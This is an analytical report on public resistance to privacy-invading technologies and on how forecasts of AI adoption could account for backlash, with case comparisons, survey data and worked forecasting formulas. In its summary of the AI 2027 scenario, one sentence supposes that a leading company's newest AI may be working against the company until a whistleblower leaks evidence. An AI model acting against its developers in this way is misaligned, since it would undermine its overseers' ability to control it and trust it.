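AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms are strongest when regulation backs them, and they vary from country to country. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they tend to be cautious. Opponents cite memorable disasters such as Fukushima for decades, though it is hard to tell whether the disasters caused the opposition or only gave it a good example.

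The privacy cases support the points about regulation and geography. American and British police had access to similar facial recognition software but used it very differently because their laws differed. The evidence on cautious regulators is weaker, because Italy's regulator let ChatGPT return within a month and Ireland's let Bard launch after four weeks. Approving a chatbot with better notices is much less risky for an official than approving a reactor.

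AI Impacts' most useful lesson for privacy may be that resistance lasts longer when those developing a technology have less to gain from it. Its strongest reason for doubting its own cases is that it isn't clear any one company or government could have captured the gains from geoengineering or faster vaccines. OpenAI, Meta and the Metropolitan Police each stood to gain directly by persisting, and they did. deCODE had less to gain once it had 80,000 volunteers, and the Icelandic project ended.

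Limits on use can also slow a technology's improvement. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest reduced construction from about 1970. None of the privacy cases shows a comparable slowdown in improvement.

AI Impacts also lists eleven plausible cases it has not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and fracking. Only one involves privacy law, and it concerns scientific studies that ethics reviews or European data protection rules prevented. This is mild evidence that privacy objections alone rarely make a society give up something very valuable, though the list is not meant to be complete.

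### Whether fears faded because they were wrong

ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) claims that dire privacy warnings "routinely fail to materialize". The seven cases give this claim mixed support. Shops have had no major RFID scandal, but police searched a hobbyists' DNA site, Singapore's police gained access to contact-tracing data, and hackers reached the records of about 7 million 23andMe customers.

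California's smart meters fit the panic cycle best, because most customers ended up with the device they had objected to. In the other cases where alarm subsided, a company or government had usually changed the product or its rules first. Retailers made clothing tags removable, the Dutch parliament let households refuse a meter, Britain deleted innocent people's DNA profiles, and OpenAI added notices and controls. Concern about camera glasses and police facial recognition has not faded.

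These changes may not be what calmed people. In the Netherlands, few people switched off remote reading, so most of the public either trusted the new rules or had never been very worried. Some specialists thought the rules were too weak. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman questioned whether the 2011 law improved privacy and argued that smart metering should be opt-in.

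Castro and McQuinn argue that warnings also fail to come true because social norms discourage many things that a technology makes possible, a point Adam Thierer highlights in his review for the Technology Liberation Front. If they are right, a fear can be reasonable when people first express it and still not come true, even without any redesign. The seven cases aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from Henwood's view that protest makes later products safer.

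The cycle also assumes that familiarity reduces fear, but adoption can create opponents. *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion* (2015) extends a standard diffusion model to include people who reject an innovation because it is spreading. In the model, when few people adopt on their own initiative, the innovation spreads slowly but reaches nearly everyone. When many do, it spreads quickly but reaches fewer people in the end. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about real products, but something similar happened with camera glasses, where objections returned after sales took off.

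### What a list of controversies leaves out

Even if the seven cases were a random sample, three serious ones would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 82 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With so few cases, some of the eight predictors will also match well by luck. If we scored each predictor in the ten rows by tossing a coin, one or two of the eight would typically match the outcome in at least seven rows. Five did so here, but whoever scored them used judgement and already knew the outcomes, and the rows are not independent. The argument for veto points therefore depends more on the reasons that courts and parliaments gave than on the count.

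The sample isn't random either, because every case in it is famous for controversy. It misses technologies like supermarket loyalty cards, which record what a named customer buys. Privacy advocates campaigned against the cards in the early 2000s, but shops kept issuing them and customers kept using them. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) reports that 52 percent of Americans worried in 2004 about how much information supermarkets collected. In a Pew survey reported in 2016, 32 percent found it unacceptable to trade such data for discounts. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the fall means little.

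Electronic tolls have also succeeded with little controversy. Drivers in the northeastern United States have used E-ZPass tags since the 1990s, although the tags record their journeys and lawyers have obtained those records for divorce cases. Hong Kong, however, abandoned a trial of electronic road charging in 1985 after objections, including some about privacy.

Adding successes lowers the estimated rate of serious effects:

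- The original seven cases give three in seven, or 43 percent.
- Loyalty cards and American electronic tolls make it three in nine, or 33 percent.
- Workplace cameras and ordinary pupil-record systems such as PowerSchool make it three in eleven, or 27 percent.
- A total of 23 successes would make it three in thirty, or 10 percent.

A fair list would also need more failures. inBloom closed, and the American government never built the National Data Center, a proposed central store of federal records that caused alarm in the 1960s. Adding both to the list of eleven gives five in thirteen, or 38 percent. Nobody has counted the quiet successes or the forgotten failures, but the successes are probably much more common, because companies introduce data-collecting products all the time and a cancelled national project usually makes the news.

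Privacy concerns can also delay technologies that eventually succeed. ITIF lists electronic health records among the technologies Americans now accept most readily, but Miller and Tucker found that state privacy laws had held back hospitals' adoption of them.

The right rate depends on whether the technology already faces an organised campaign. For a new technology that collects personal data but has not yet faced a campaign, the reference class should include all the quiet successes, and the rate may be 10 percent or less. If it already faces a campaign, the class should still include loyalty cards but not most quiet products. Adding only the cards gives a rate of three in eight, or 38 percent.

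## How forecasts of AI adoption treat public resistance

Most published forecasts of AI have no way to include the 38 percent rate of serious effects, even though AI already faces organised campaigns. The rate may also be an imperfect starting point for a forecast, because the strongest campaigns of 2026 are about electricity, jobs and schools more than privacy.

### Capability, products and use

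Forecasts of AI often conflate what AI can do, what companies offer, and what people and firms use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built their 2025 essay and newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, around the gaps between these. "Deployment is not diffusion," they write. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many of them may never use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using one on any given day.

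AI capability has advanced fastest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with three forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. This turned out to be wrong in 2026, when AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

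Use has grown quickly by some measures and slowly by others:

- OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide.
- A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 percent.
- In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

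A forecaster could say that AI has reached 16, 25 or 53 percent of its American market, depending on the definition. The business figure can be lower than the employee figure because it counts each firm once, regardless of size, and because employees may use AI that their employer didn't buy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that ChatGPT's early growth soon flattened, since it took about a year to go from 100 to 200 million users. Later growth weakened that argument. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts ChatGPT at about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Later evidence better supports their point about depth of use. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI, the public not so much* (2026) cites a survey in which 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment.

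Slow use of AI is not evidence of public resistance, because it can have other causes. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that there was more resistance to AI's "diffusion" than he had expected. But firms also have to redesign work around a new tool, which can slow its use, and Altman, whose company sells such a tool, may find it easier to blame resistance than the product.

### Where forecasts leave room for opposition

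Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people must learn new habits, organisations must change and legislatures must rewrite rules. In *AI Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists "laws and norms" among the speed limits on the last stage of diffusion. Public opposition could slow adoption through either, but he and Kapoor give it no separate weight. They also decline to write dated scenarios, so forecasters have no number to adjust.

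Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and three others. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the story, public opposition is common but does not slow the leading AI company. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove. Officials know that AI is "deeply unpopular with the public", but they are more afraid of losing to China, so they offer job training and unemployment insurance and carry on. The government steps in only after a whistleblower leaks evidence in October 2027 that the company's newest AI may be working against it.

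The scenario implicitly assumes that opposition has little effect until a scandal gives politicians a reason to act. The privacy cases only partly support this, because the Dutch Senate acted without a scandal.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead had left opposition out of their forecasts. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. The group's earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but they admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite. The new assumption is clearer, but anyone who wants to predict actual dates now has to add an estimate of the slowdown.

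The same update compares *AI 2027* with events and finds progress running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The largest error was in public salience, or how prominent AI is among people's concerns. The survey Kokotajlo's group had chosen showed no increase, although the group thinks AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier. The group also wants a slowdown, and according to Semafor, its July 2026 plan asks the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI research temporarily. But its forecast dates do not account for the probability of a slowdown.

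Expert surveys differ in whether their questions leave room for public resistance. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", which excludes resistance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel that asks AI experts about actual use. In the panel's first results, the median expert expected AI to assist with about 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. Anyone answering that question has to allow for resistance, but the answer doesn't show how much they allowed. Asking the same experts for a second forecast that assumes no new restrictions would separate that allowance from the rest of the forecast.

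Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built an economic model called GATE. In GATE, investment in computing power increases the share of tasks that AI can do, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. The factors that slow this cycle are economic, such as the cost of investing very quickly, and the model has no variable for public opposition. Somebody who expected towns to keep refusing data centres could approximate this by raising the cost of investment, but would have to estimate the size of the increase separately.

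The British government's scenarios come closest to including opposition. Adoption is one of their six main uncertainties, and it includes the question "will the public trust it". But the Government Office for Science gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. The scenarios therefore cannot include a British equivalent of the Dutch Senate's refusal.

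| Forecast | What it covers | Public opposition |
|---|---|---|
| AI as Normal Technology | Use across the economy | Possible through laws and norms, with no weight of its own |
| *AI 2027* | Capability and politics | Part of the story, with little effect before a leak |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Capability | Left out by assumption |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Capability | Left out by instruction |
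| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Use, among other things | Included in each answer, but not separately |
| GATE | Automation and economic growth | Left out |
| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios for 2030 | A question about trust, with no probabilities |

Older commentary was more explicit about public resistance. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* argued that social attitudes, as well as costs, would slow AI adoption, and cited a survey in which over 70 percent of drivers were too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle. It gave no estimate of the delay, and the survey measured only what people said they would do.

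The main disagreement between the two camps is whether better AI can overcome the barriers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that within two to ten years AI will improve itself so much that today's limits on it will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the AI, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Public opposition is one such limit, because a smarter model doesn't overturn a ballot result, though it could weaken opposition indirectly by making the benefits more obvious or by needing fewer data centres.

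### Votes, school bans and polls

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

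Voters turned quickly against local data centres, according to polling by Heatmap, a climate news site, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026). In September 2025, they supported a new data centre in their community by a margin of 2 points. By February 2026, they opposed one by 24 points.

Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports a record number of data-centre cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 and quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who call public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". That may be too strong, because developers also cancel projects for lack of power or money, and a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. Opposition was probably already strongest in the places that held votes.

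When a town refuses a data centre, its residents can still use chatbots. But if many towns refuse, they limit the computing power available to everyone, which would lead to higher prices or rationing. Either can hold back adoption, as OpenAI's pause on new subscriptions did in 2023.

School bans restrict AI use directly. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These are the country's two largest school districts. Like the bans on camera glasses in courts, these restrictions apply only in particular places, so pupils can still use a chatbot at home.

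Ojha's *AI has a PR problem* cites a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 26 percent of registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. Willison (2026) recommends an essay by the journalist Nilay Patel on why AI is unpopular while ChatGPT's usage keeps soaring. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did in the privacy cases suggests that it is normal for a technology's use to grow while it is unpopular.

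People can also dislike AI without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to rally the public over AI risk, notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low beside others. When few voters care strongly, elites and institutions largely decide policy, and the paper expects them to favour the industry in the United States. The November votes show that this can change when the issue is a data centre nearby.

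### How privacy ranks among the objections

Privacy is among the most common worries about AI. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post by Artificial Futures, cites a finding that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. According to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026), 56 percent of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. The figures come from different questions put to different groups, so they don't show that people worry more about privacy than about jobs.

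A British survey of nearly 3,000 adults allows a fairer comparison, but only among the group friendliest to AI. In that group, 95 percent believed that AI leads to fake photos and videos, 68 percent that it reduces privacy, and 44 percent that it threatens children's safety.

People's actions in 2026 suggest a different order. The main complaints behind the data-centre votes were about electricity, water and air, and the largest school restrictions concerned children. The main new privacy restrictions applied to camera glasses, while chatbots kept gaining users. This may reflect where people had the power to block something as much as how strongly they felt, since a town can vote on a data centre but not on how OpenAI stores its residents' chats.

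The 38 percent rate therefore applies to privacy campaigns against particular uses of AI, such as camera glasses that identify strangers or an assistant that records the screen, rather than to public resistance to AI as a whole. It may still be too high for chatbots, since most privacy delays to AI products so far have lasted under a year.

Objections to AI that are not about privacy need different comparisons. Disputes over data centres are more like those over nuclear plants, which concern a site and its neighbours, and nuclear power shows that such disputes can limit construction for decades. Fear of job losses is closer to the resistance that Juma studied, and the privacy cases offer little guide to it. The lessons that carry over from the privacy cases are the importance of veto points and of the intention gap.

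### Whether the backlash will fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues from past technologies that the economic backlash against AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless." In the 1470s a Venetian monk, Filippo de Strata, asked the city's ruler to act against the printing press as a threat to morals and to the income of scribes like him. The ruler ignored him. In the 1810s the Luddites smashed textile machines in England, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence. The textile industry employed up to a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose their trade.

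It also acknowledges the best argument against its conclusion, which is that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who are far more numerous than skilled weavers were and have much more influence over politics and the media. One reader replied on Transformer that these professionals can do far more to control how AI spreads than Luddites or scribes could, because they shape policy, regulation and news coverage. Another objected that people accept old technologies because they grew up with them, which doesn't show that the original critics were wrong.

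The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. A list of printing, mechanised looms and radio includes only technologies that survived, which is the same bias as in ITIF's choice of photography and the transistor. The article also sets a low standard, since it says that workers have rarely blocked a technology entirely and in the long run. Dutch households eventually got smart meters, but a forecast that ignored the Senate would have been off by two or three years.

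The comparison of winners and losers is harder to judge. In the British survey, 68 percent said AI will mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10 percent said it will benefit the working or middle class. If people don't expect to gain, they have less reason to ignore the losers' complaints. But more than a billion people use chatbots every week and presumably find them useful.

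The argument about professionals has some support in the privacy cases. Doctors who refused to hand over records helped to defeat Iceland's health database, and a legal opinion influenced the Dutch Senate. But these professionals were defending privacy, and their own jobs were not at stake. So far, doctors are adopting AI and choosing which tasks to use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used it, often for tasks like transcribing notes, while the share asking a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. The clearest defeats for AI in 2026 came from town voters and school districts, which neither side emphasises. New laws reserving legal advice or diagnosis for licensed people would be better evidence of professionals' power.

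Artificial Futures predicts that politicians will matter more than any profession in resistance to AI. It argues that a party will eventually campaign to ban AI outright, because that is an easier message than careful regulation. It places 45 percent of British adults in two groups ready to support such a campaign, although only 31 percent of one group have ever used AI. As with privacy, many of these people may never act on their opposition.

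Worried consumers have to give something up to act on their worry, but worried voters can restrict a technology for everyone while giving up almost nothing themselves. So although high chatbot use is good evidence that people won't boycott AI, it is only weak evidence that they won't vote against it.

Transformer ends by arguing that the more labour a technology could save, the more serious the barriers it is likely to meet. Most of the forecasts leave this out. If it is right, opposition to AI will grow as AI improves, and forecasts that assume the fastest feasible progress will be furthest from actual adoption when AI is improving fastest.

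## Adding public resistance to a forecast of AI adoption

A forecast that leaves out public resistance is still useful, because a forecaster can treat it as the counterfactual and adjust it for the chance of a backlash. The adjustment takes six steps:

1. Split AI into separate uses, such as drafting emails at work or scanning faces in the street. One model may power both, but different people object to them and different bodies can stop them.
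2. Draw the adoption curve that each use would follow without resistance, using the logistic formula.
3. Score each use on the features that went with serious resistance in the privacy cases.
4. Assign odds to four outcomes (no effect, a delay, a lower ceiling and cancellation) so that they add up to 100 percent.
5. Multiply the adoption level under each outcome by its odds, and add the results.
6. Revise the odds when a signal chosen in advance appears, such as a court ruling.

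As a formula:

Forecast(t) = P(no effect) × A(t) + P(delay) × A(t − d) + P(lower ceiling) × c × A(t)

A(t) is adoption without resistance, d is the delay in years, and c is the fraction of the adoption ceiling that remains. Cancellation adds nothing to the forecast because adoption is then zero.

The forecast does not assign redesign a separate probability. A redesign that takes more than a year counts as a delay, and one that removes a use counts as a lower ceiling on adoption. Any other redesign counts as no effect, even though people are then adopting a different product.

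### Starting from past cases

Reference class forecasting means assigning odds by starting from similar cases. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had still guessed about two years, and the team ended up taking eight years.

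The team took an "inside view", basing its guess on the details of its own project, while the expert gave the "outside view", based on what happened to similar projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the outside view moves the best guess towards the average for similar projects and widens the range of likely outcomes to match theirs.

The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* reports that it has been more accurate than conventional forecasting. But planners can look up the costs of many finished railways and roads, whereas the 38 percent rate comes from only eight privacy cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that projects with few precedents are especially likely to benefit from an outside view, even though choosing a reference class for them is harder. This is a convincing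 argument for using the method to correct over-optimism, but a rate based on eight cases is still imprecise.

An unusual case can also do better than its reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compared 43 expert forecasts of Amazon's sales growth, ranging from 14 to 23 percent, with the record of 1,073 similar firms. The forecasts looked optimistic against that record, and the paper recommends asking for good reasons before accepting such a forecast. But Amazon's sales grew by about 20 percent in 2019. AI may be a similar exception, so the 38 percent rate is a starting point that can be adjusted with evidence about a particular use.

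### A worked example

Without resistance, an AI product in this example would level off at 80 percent of possible users, with a speed of 0.8 a year and a midpoint at year 4. A backlash might delay it by two years, lower its ceiling to 72 percent or cancel it. These inputs and the odds below are illustrative. The odds of these three effects add up to 40 percent, close to the rate for technologies that already face an organised campaign. Delay gets most of the 40 percent because cancelling a whole use of AI would mean stopping every supplier, whereas Iceland's health database depended on one company.

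At year 5, the curve without resistance gives 80 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 55 percent. A two-year delay moves the midpoint to year 6, which gives 80 / (1 + exp(0.8)), or 25 percent. The lower ceiling gives 72 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 50 percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points each outcome takes off the forecast, weighted by its probability.

| Outcome | Odds | Year 5 | Year 12 | Points lost, year 5 | Points lost, year 12 |
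|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 55% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Two-year delay | 25% | 25% | 79% | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Ceiling of 72% | 10% | 50% | 72% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cancellation | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Forecast | 100% | 44% | 75% | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The forecast for year 5 is 0.60 × 55 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 0, or 44 percent. The same method gives 75 percent for year 12.

Delay causes about 70 percent of the loss at year 5, when adoption is climbing steeply and a two-year delay makes a large difference. By year 12 the delayed curve has almost caught up, and cancellation causes about four-fifths of the loss. The chance and length of a delay therefore matter most when forecasting the next few years, but over a longer period it matters more whether anybody could end the use or permanently limit it.

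The 44 percent is an average that matches none of the four outcomes. A forecaster should also publish the spread, including the 30 percent chance that adoption at year 5 is 25 percent or less.

Raising the probability of cancellation from 5 to 15 percent, and lowering the probability of no effect by the same amount, cuts forecast adoption from 44 to 39 percent at year 5 and from 75 to 67 percent at year 12. Small changes in the probability of cancellation greatly affect long forecasts, and this probability is the hardest to estimate because cancellations are rare.

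The curve without resistance can matter even more. If its midpoint is year 5 instead of year 4, the forecast for year 5 drops from 44 to 31 percent. That is 13 points, compared with 11 for all resistance combined, and a one-year error in the midpoint is easy to make for a young technology.

### Scoring three uses

Five features each fitted seven of the ten rows in the comparison of privacy cases. In the table below, 1 means a feature is clearly present, 0.5 partly present and 0 absent.

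| Feature | Office assistant | Live face scanning by British police | Compulsory citizen scoring in an EU country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A veto point that objectors can use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harm to bystanders | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit goes to an institution | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data used beyond its original purpose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The total suggests whether to start above or below the base rate, and the forecaster then adjusts the odds using what is known about the particular use. The features fitted the cases too loosely to support a formula for converting the total into odds. The next table gives one reasonable set of odds. It applies the curve and outcomes from the worked example to all three uses, so that only the odds differ.

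| Use | No effect | Delay | Lower ceiling | Cancellation | Forecast, year 5 | Forecast, year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 85% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 51% | 79% |
| Live face scanning | 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 45% | 74% |
| Citizen scoring | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 18% | 30% |

Some employers require staff to use AI office assistants, which draft emails and summarise meetings. These assistants also process the words of colleagues and customers who never chose them, but they help workers straight away. Regulators have delayed chatbots, mostly by less than a year. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that half of American adults use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, although more of them expect AI to affect them badly than well. In MIT Technology Review's view, people resent companies' efforts to push AI into everything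 more than they resent the technology. If so, people who resist office assistants will mostly demand an off switch, which would barely change the adoption curve.

Live face scanning scores much higher, since nobody in a crowd can refuse it. But British police already use it widely, and ministers are paying for more. In a survey published by the Home Office, 88 percent of people thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects. That figure includes people who would accept it only in rare emergencies, so it is weak evidence of support for routine scanning.

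The British backlash will most likely limit where police can scan. The law the Home Office announced in November 2026 would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. A strict reading would rule out many deployments, but officers could claim that wanted people might be on almost any busy high street. Campaigners had asked for legislation. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that the technology spread through police forces and private companies without any specific law.

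A forecast of face scanning should count deployments rather than police forces, because a force that scans one street a year still counts as an adopter. It should also estimate probabilities separately for each country. In the EU, where the AI Act already bans most live scanning by police, nearly all the probability would shift to a lower peak in use or to cancellation.

A compulsory system that scores citizens has all five features. The closest precedent is SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records from many government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court ruled that the law behind it broke Article 8, the privacy right that lawyers had used against compulsory smart meters (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court found too little transparency and too few safeguards (*Social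 Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*). SyRI covered only fraud, so a general score for every citizen would be harder to defend.

The AI Act also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. The ban took effect in February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It is still unclear how strictly regulators will read the ban, and a government might defend a narrow score as proportionate. The odds therefore include a 25 percent chance of a lower ceiling.

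Vietnam came close to introducing a mild version. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam police put forward points-based digital citizen ratings with tax, fee incentives* (2025) describes a draft from the Ministry of Public Security that would have given points to users of the national identity app. Those with at least 350 points would have been "active digital citizens", those with 100 to 349 "basic", and the rest unranked. The ministry said it would not use the scores to punish anyone or restrict their rights, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *MPS proposes digital citizen scoring system on VNeID*.

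Many people objected online, mainly to the scoring and ranking of citizens (The Vietnamese's *Scoring Citizens via VNeID* (2026)). An official at the Ministry of Justice warned that scoring could create psychological barriers (Nhan Dan's *Viet Nam lays legal foundations for the development of digital citizens*). The final resolution of 9 July 2026 dropped the ranking but kept incentives to use the app (The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam Drops ‘Citizen Ranking’ in New 2026 Digital Citizen Resolution* (2026)).

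Vietnam is a one-party state, and its government changed the plan in about seven months without a court ruling, so a country without independent courts can still see a redesign. Cancellation is much less likely if the country's leaders badly want the system. In China, a legal scholar recently warned that adding AI to the social rating framework could create large-scale surveillance (IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026)), but the warning can't stop a government programme. A forecast for China should move most of the 60 percent assigned to "cancellation" to "no effect".

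### Updating on signals

Good signals are decisions that bind somebody, or records of what people did. Useful ones to watch include:

- the final wording of Britain's Police Reform Bill, which would contain the new facial recognition rules, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026);
- the first penalty under the AI Act's prohibitions;
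- the Norwegian parliament's decision on smart glasses;
- the share of staff who switch off an assistant when their employer lets them.

Polls are weaker signals because people often don't do what they say they will. Counts of proposed laws are also weaker signals. *Media Monitor* mentions more than 2,100 AI bills across American states, but most bills never become law.

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move the probabilities. A forecaster multiplies the old probability of each outcome by the chance of seeing the signal if that outcome is coming, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a regulator opens a formal case against the product in the worked example, and the chance of such a case is 10 percent if resistance will have no effect, 50 percent if it will cause a delay, 40 percent if it will lower the ceiling and 60 percent if it will end the use.

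| Outcome | Old odds | Chance of a case | Product | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 10% | 6.0% | 24% |
| Delay | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 49% |
| Lower ceiling | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 16% |
| Cancellation | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 12% |

The forecast falls from 44 to 33 percent at year 5 and from 75 to 69 percent at year 12. If no regulator opens a case, the same rule raises it to 48 percent at year 5 and 77 percent at year 12. Forecasters often forget to update when nothing happens, which is one reason they should choose their signals in advance.

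### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Public resistance is likely to delay AI for less time than it delayed equipment, because companies can release and change AI features through software updates. Dutch senators had months to study smart meters before fitters reached most homes, but a company can add an AI feature to millions of phones overnight, before any parliament has discussed it. The company can also withdraw or change the feature quickly, as OpenAI did in Italy. If the delay in the worked example is one year instead of two, the forecast for year 5 rises from 44 to 48 percent.

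Users can also reach many AI services from abroad. Italians searched for ways around the ChatGPT ban within days, so a national ban may reduce adoption without ending it. Workarounds help individuals more than institutions, since a hospital or bank can't rely on a service that its regulator has blocked.

Firms can adopt AI without anybody outside noticing. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, so protest can't begin until a leak or a lawsuit reveals it. Resistance to such uses will tend to come late, after adoption is high. If cancellation in the worked example comes only after year 5, the forecast for that year is 47 percent instead of 44, but the forecast for year 12 doesn't change. A forecaster who treats a few quiet years as proof of acceptance would miss the later resistance.

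Rivalry between countries makes governments reluctant to pause the development of stronger models, so AI as a whole is less likely to be cancelled. It has much less influence on particular uses, because a school district can ban chatbots, or a court can ban camera glasses, without helping China compete.

Perhaps the most important difference is that many products run on the same few models, so one incident can damage all of them. If ten uses each have a 5 percent chance of cancellation, the average loss is half a use, whether or not the risks are connected. But the chance of losing three or more is about 1 percent if the risks are independent, and 5 percent if they all come from a single incident that would end all ten uses. Adding up separate forecasts therefore gives the right average but underestimates the chance of a very bad outcome. A forecaster can correct this by first estimating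 the chance of a major incident, then estimating each use's chance of cancellation with and without one.

### Diffusion models that include opposition

Some researchers build opposition into the adoption curve itself, usually by extending the Bass model. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey this family of models. The basic equation is

Growth in F = (1 − F) × (p + q × F)

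F is the share of people who have adopted, p is the influence of advertising and personal initiative, and q is the influence of existing adopters. Everyone eventually adopts in the basic model, so it cannot represent permanent resistance.

Langrené and colleagues cover a variant that includes people who give the product up. If a fraction m of adopters stop each year and p is very small, adoption levels off at about 1 − m/q of the original ceiling. With a q of 0.8 and an m of 0.08, that is 90 percent, the same proportional cut as from 80 to 72 percent in the worked example. A forecaster can therefore use cancellation records to estimate a lower ceiling.

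Another approach is to model people who persuade others not to adopt. Moldovan and Goldenberg (2004), in *Cellular automata modeling of resistance to innovations*, simulated markets of 2,500 consumers in which between 0.4 and 1 percent were "resistance leaders", well-connected people who always reject the product and warn others. In one comparison, the resistance leaders made the final market 17 percent smaller. Adding equally well-connected supporters recovered only about 3 of those 17 percentage points. Advertising helped little, because it also alerted the resistance leaders.

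*The Bass diffusion model* (2024) describes simulations in which some relationships are hostile, so that one person's adoption makes another less likely to adopt. Final adoption falls from 100 percent as the share of hostile relationships grows. In *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (2012), consumers differ in how much they resist change, and some are contrarians who do the opposite of the majority.

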